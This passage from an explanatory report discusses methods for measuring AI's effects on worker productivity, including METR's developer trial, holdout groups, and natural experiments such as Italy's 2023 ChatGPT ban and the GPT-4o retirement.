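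In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable and that it was redesigning the study. The main reason was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

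Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial comparable only for the tasks that people submit, so the trial will underestimate the time AI saves if people withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

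Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. This is a separate problem because it makes the arms differ in more than AI use. If people drop their longest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the remaining tasks in that arm will be shorter, and working without AI will look faster than it is.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the true gain, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a reliable measure of progress, because the ten who came back were those still willing to work without AI.

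Each alternative METR is considering has a drawback. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but would bring back the problem of the fixed list. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also prevent this selection, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more people to comply, but would reveal even less about slow effects. The invented foundation is slightly better placed because it hands out the files, so officers cannot choose which ones to submit. Officers could still decline to join the trial, and those who found model A most useful would have the most reason to decline.

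### Holdout groups

An organisation can avoid part of this problem by setting aside a holdout group, a random share of people who keep the old arrangement while everyone else gets the model. Long-run effects appear as a growing gap between the two groups. A company with 100,000 users can hold back 1% and have 1,000 people to compare, but 5% of the invented foundation's officers is one person, which is too few for a useful comparison.

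Holdouts become less useful over time. Members may use chatbots at home, ask to leave the group or resign. The model can also affect them indirectly. If applicants learn to write for model A, for example, officers in the holdout will read those applications too, so comparing the groups will miss that effect. A holdout from *updates*, in which some officers keep last year's version, would be easier to accept but would last only as long as the supplier offered that version.

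Researchers could also pay people to give up the model. In its survey, METR asked what people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for one month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously, an AI model had estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and what employees would pay is a poor measure of tools that mainly benefit their employers. It suggests repeating the exercise with some chance that people actually lose the tools for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully. Randomly choosing who loses access among people who accepted the same price would also provide a month-long comparison group.

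### Bans, outages and retirements

When nobody will run such an experiment, researchers can look for an event that took the model away from some people but not others. On 31 March 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy until 28 April. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed people in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counted their new projects and code contributions for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards.

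They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the trend in the other two countries as a guide to what would have happened in Italy:

effect = (Italy during the ban ÷ Italy before) ÷ (France and Portugal during the ban ÷ France and Portugal before) − 1

The result was 0.936 − 1, a fall of 6.4%. The published standard error implies a range of about 2% to 10%.

This is an effect of ChatGPT only if output in Italy would otherwise have followed the trend in France and Portugal. Bonabi and colleagues checked the eight weeks before the ban and found no statistically significant differences in trend. But the weekly estimates suggest that Italian output was already falling. Relative to the other countries, it was about 6% higher in the first two of those weeks than in the week just before the ban. If we average the published weekly figures and compare the ban with only the four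 weeks before it, the fall is about 4%. Even if the earlier decline was not statistically significant, it can still account for part of an effect this small.

A second assumption is that Italians lost access to AI help. Some may have hidden their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which would make the measured effect too small. Bonabi and colleagues found similar results in the first week alone, when fewer people would have set one up. They also checked whether people had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% on others. They treat these drops as similar, and the difference could easily be chance, but one would expect a smaller drop in the supported languages if some people had switched.

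Third, the fall measures the benefit of having ChatGPT only if losing a tool is the reverse of gaining it. The newest quarter of users had the largest fall, 15.2%, and did not fully recover in the four weeks after the ban. Part of that fall may have occurred because the ban disrupted people who had learned to work with ChatGPT, leaving them worse off than if ChatGPT had never existed.

Other analyses of the same ban reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, and that Italians quickly turned to VPNs. The paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reported that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users did less routine work. Bonabi and colleagues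 attribute their different result to studying a longer period than Kreitmeir and Raschky, who compared four days before the ban with four days after. None of these studies had data on who had been using ChatGPT, a limitation that *AI and jobs* (2025) also notes. The ban is decent evidence that losing ChatGPT affected programmers' output, but it does not reliably show how much.

Outages are harder to foresee than bans and retirements, so people have little chance to prepare. They are also too short for anyone to relearn a skill or find another way of working. Retirements are permanent but make poor experiments. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how the company restored it for paying users after protests, then retired it in 2026. A notice listed in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) shows that OpenAI announced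 the retirement on 29 January, so users had time to switch before it took effect in February. The model also disappeared for everyone at once, leaving no obvious control group. According to posts analysed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), many users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. If their output fell, the fall could reflect both the difference between the models and the loss of what they had learned.

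Following people for longer after such an event does not solve the problem, because other things change in the meantime. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses changes in the price and quality of AI models as natural experiments, and compares reviews from unverified and verified customers in the seven days before and after each change. It avoids longer windows, even of 10 or 14 days, because unrelated events would be more likely to affect the reviews. Such natural experiments therefore reveal little about how effects compound or how standards change.

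An organisation can run a longer comparison if it plans one before everyone has the model. The hypothetical foundation could introduce model A to its regional offices in random order over several years, without taking it away from anyone who already relies on it. Its four offices would be too few for a precise estimate, so it would need to run the trial jointly with other organisations.
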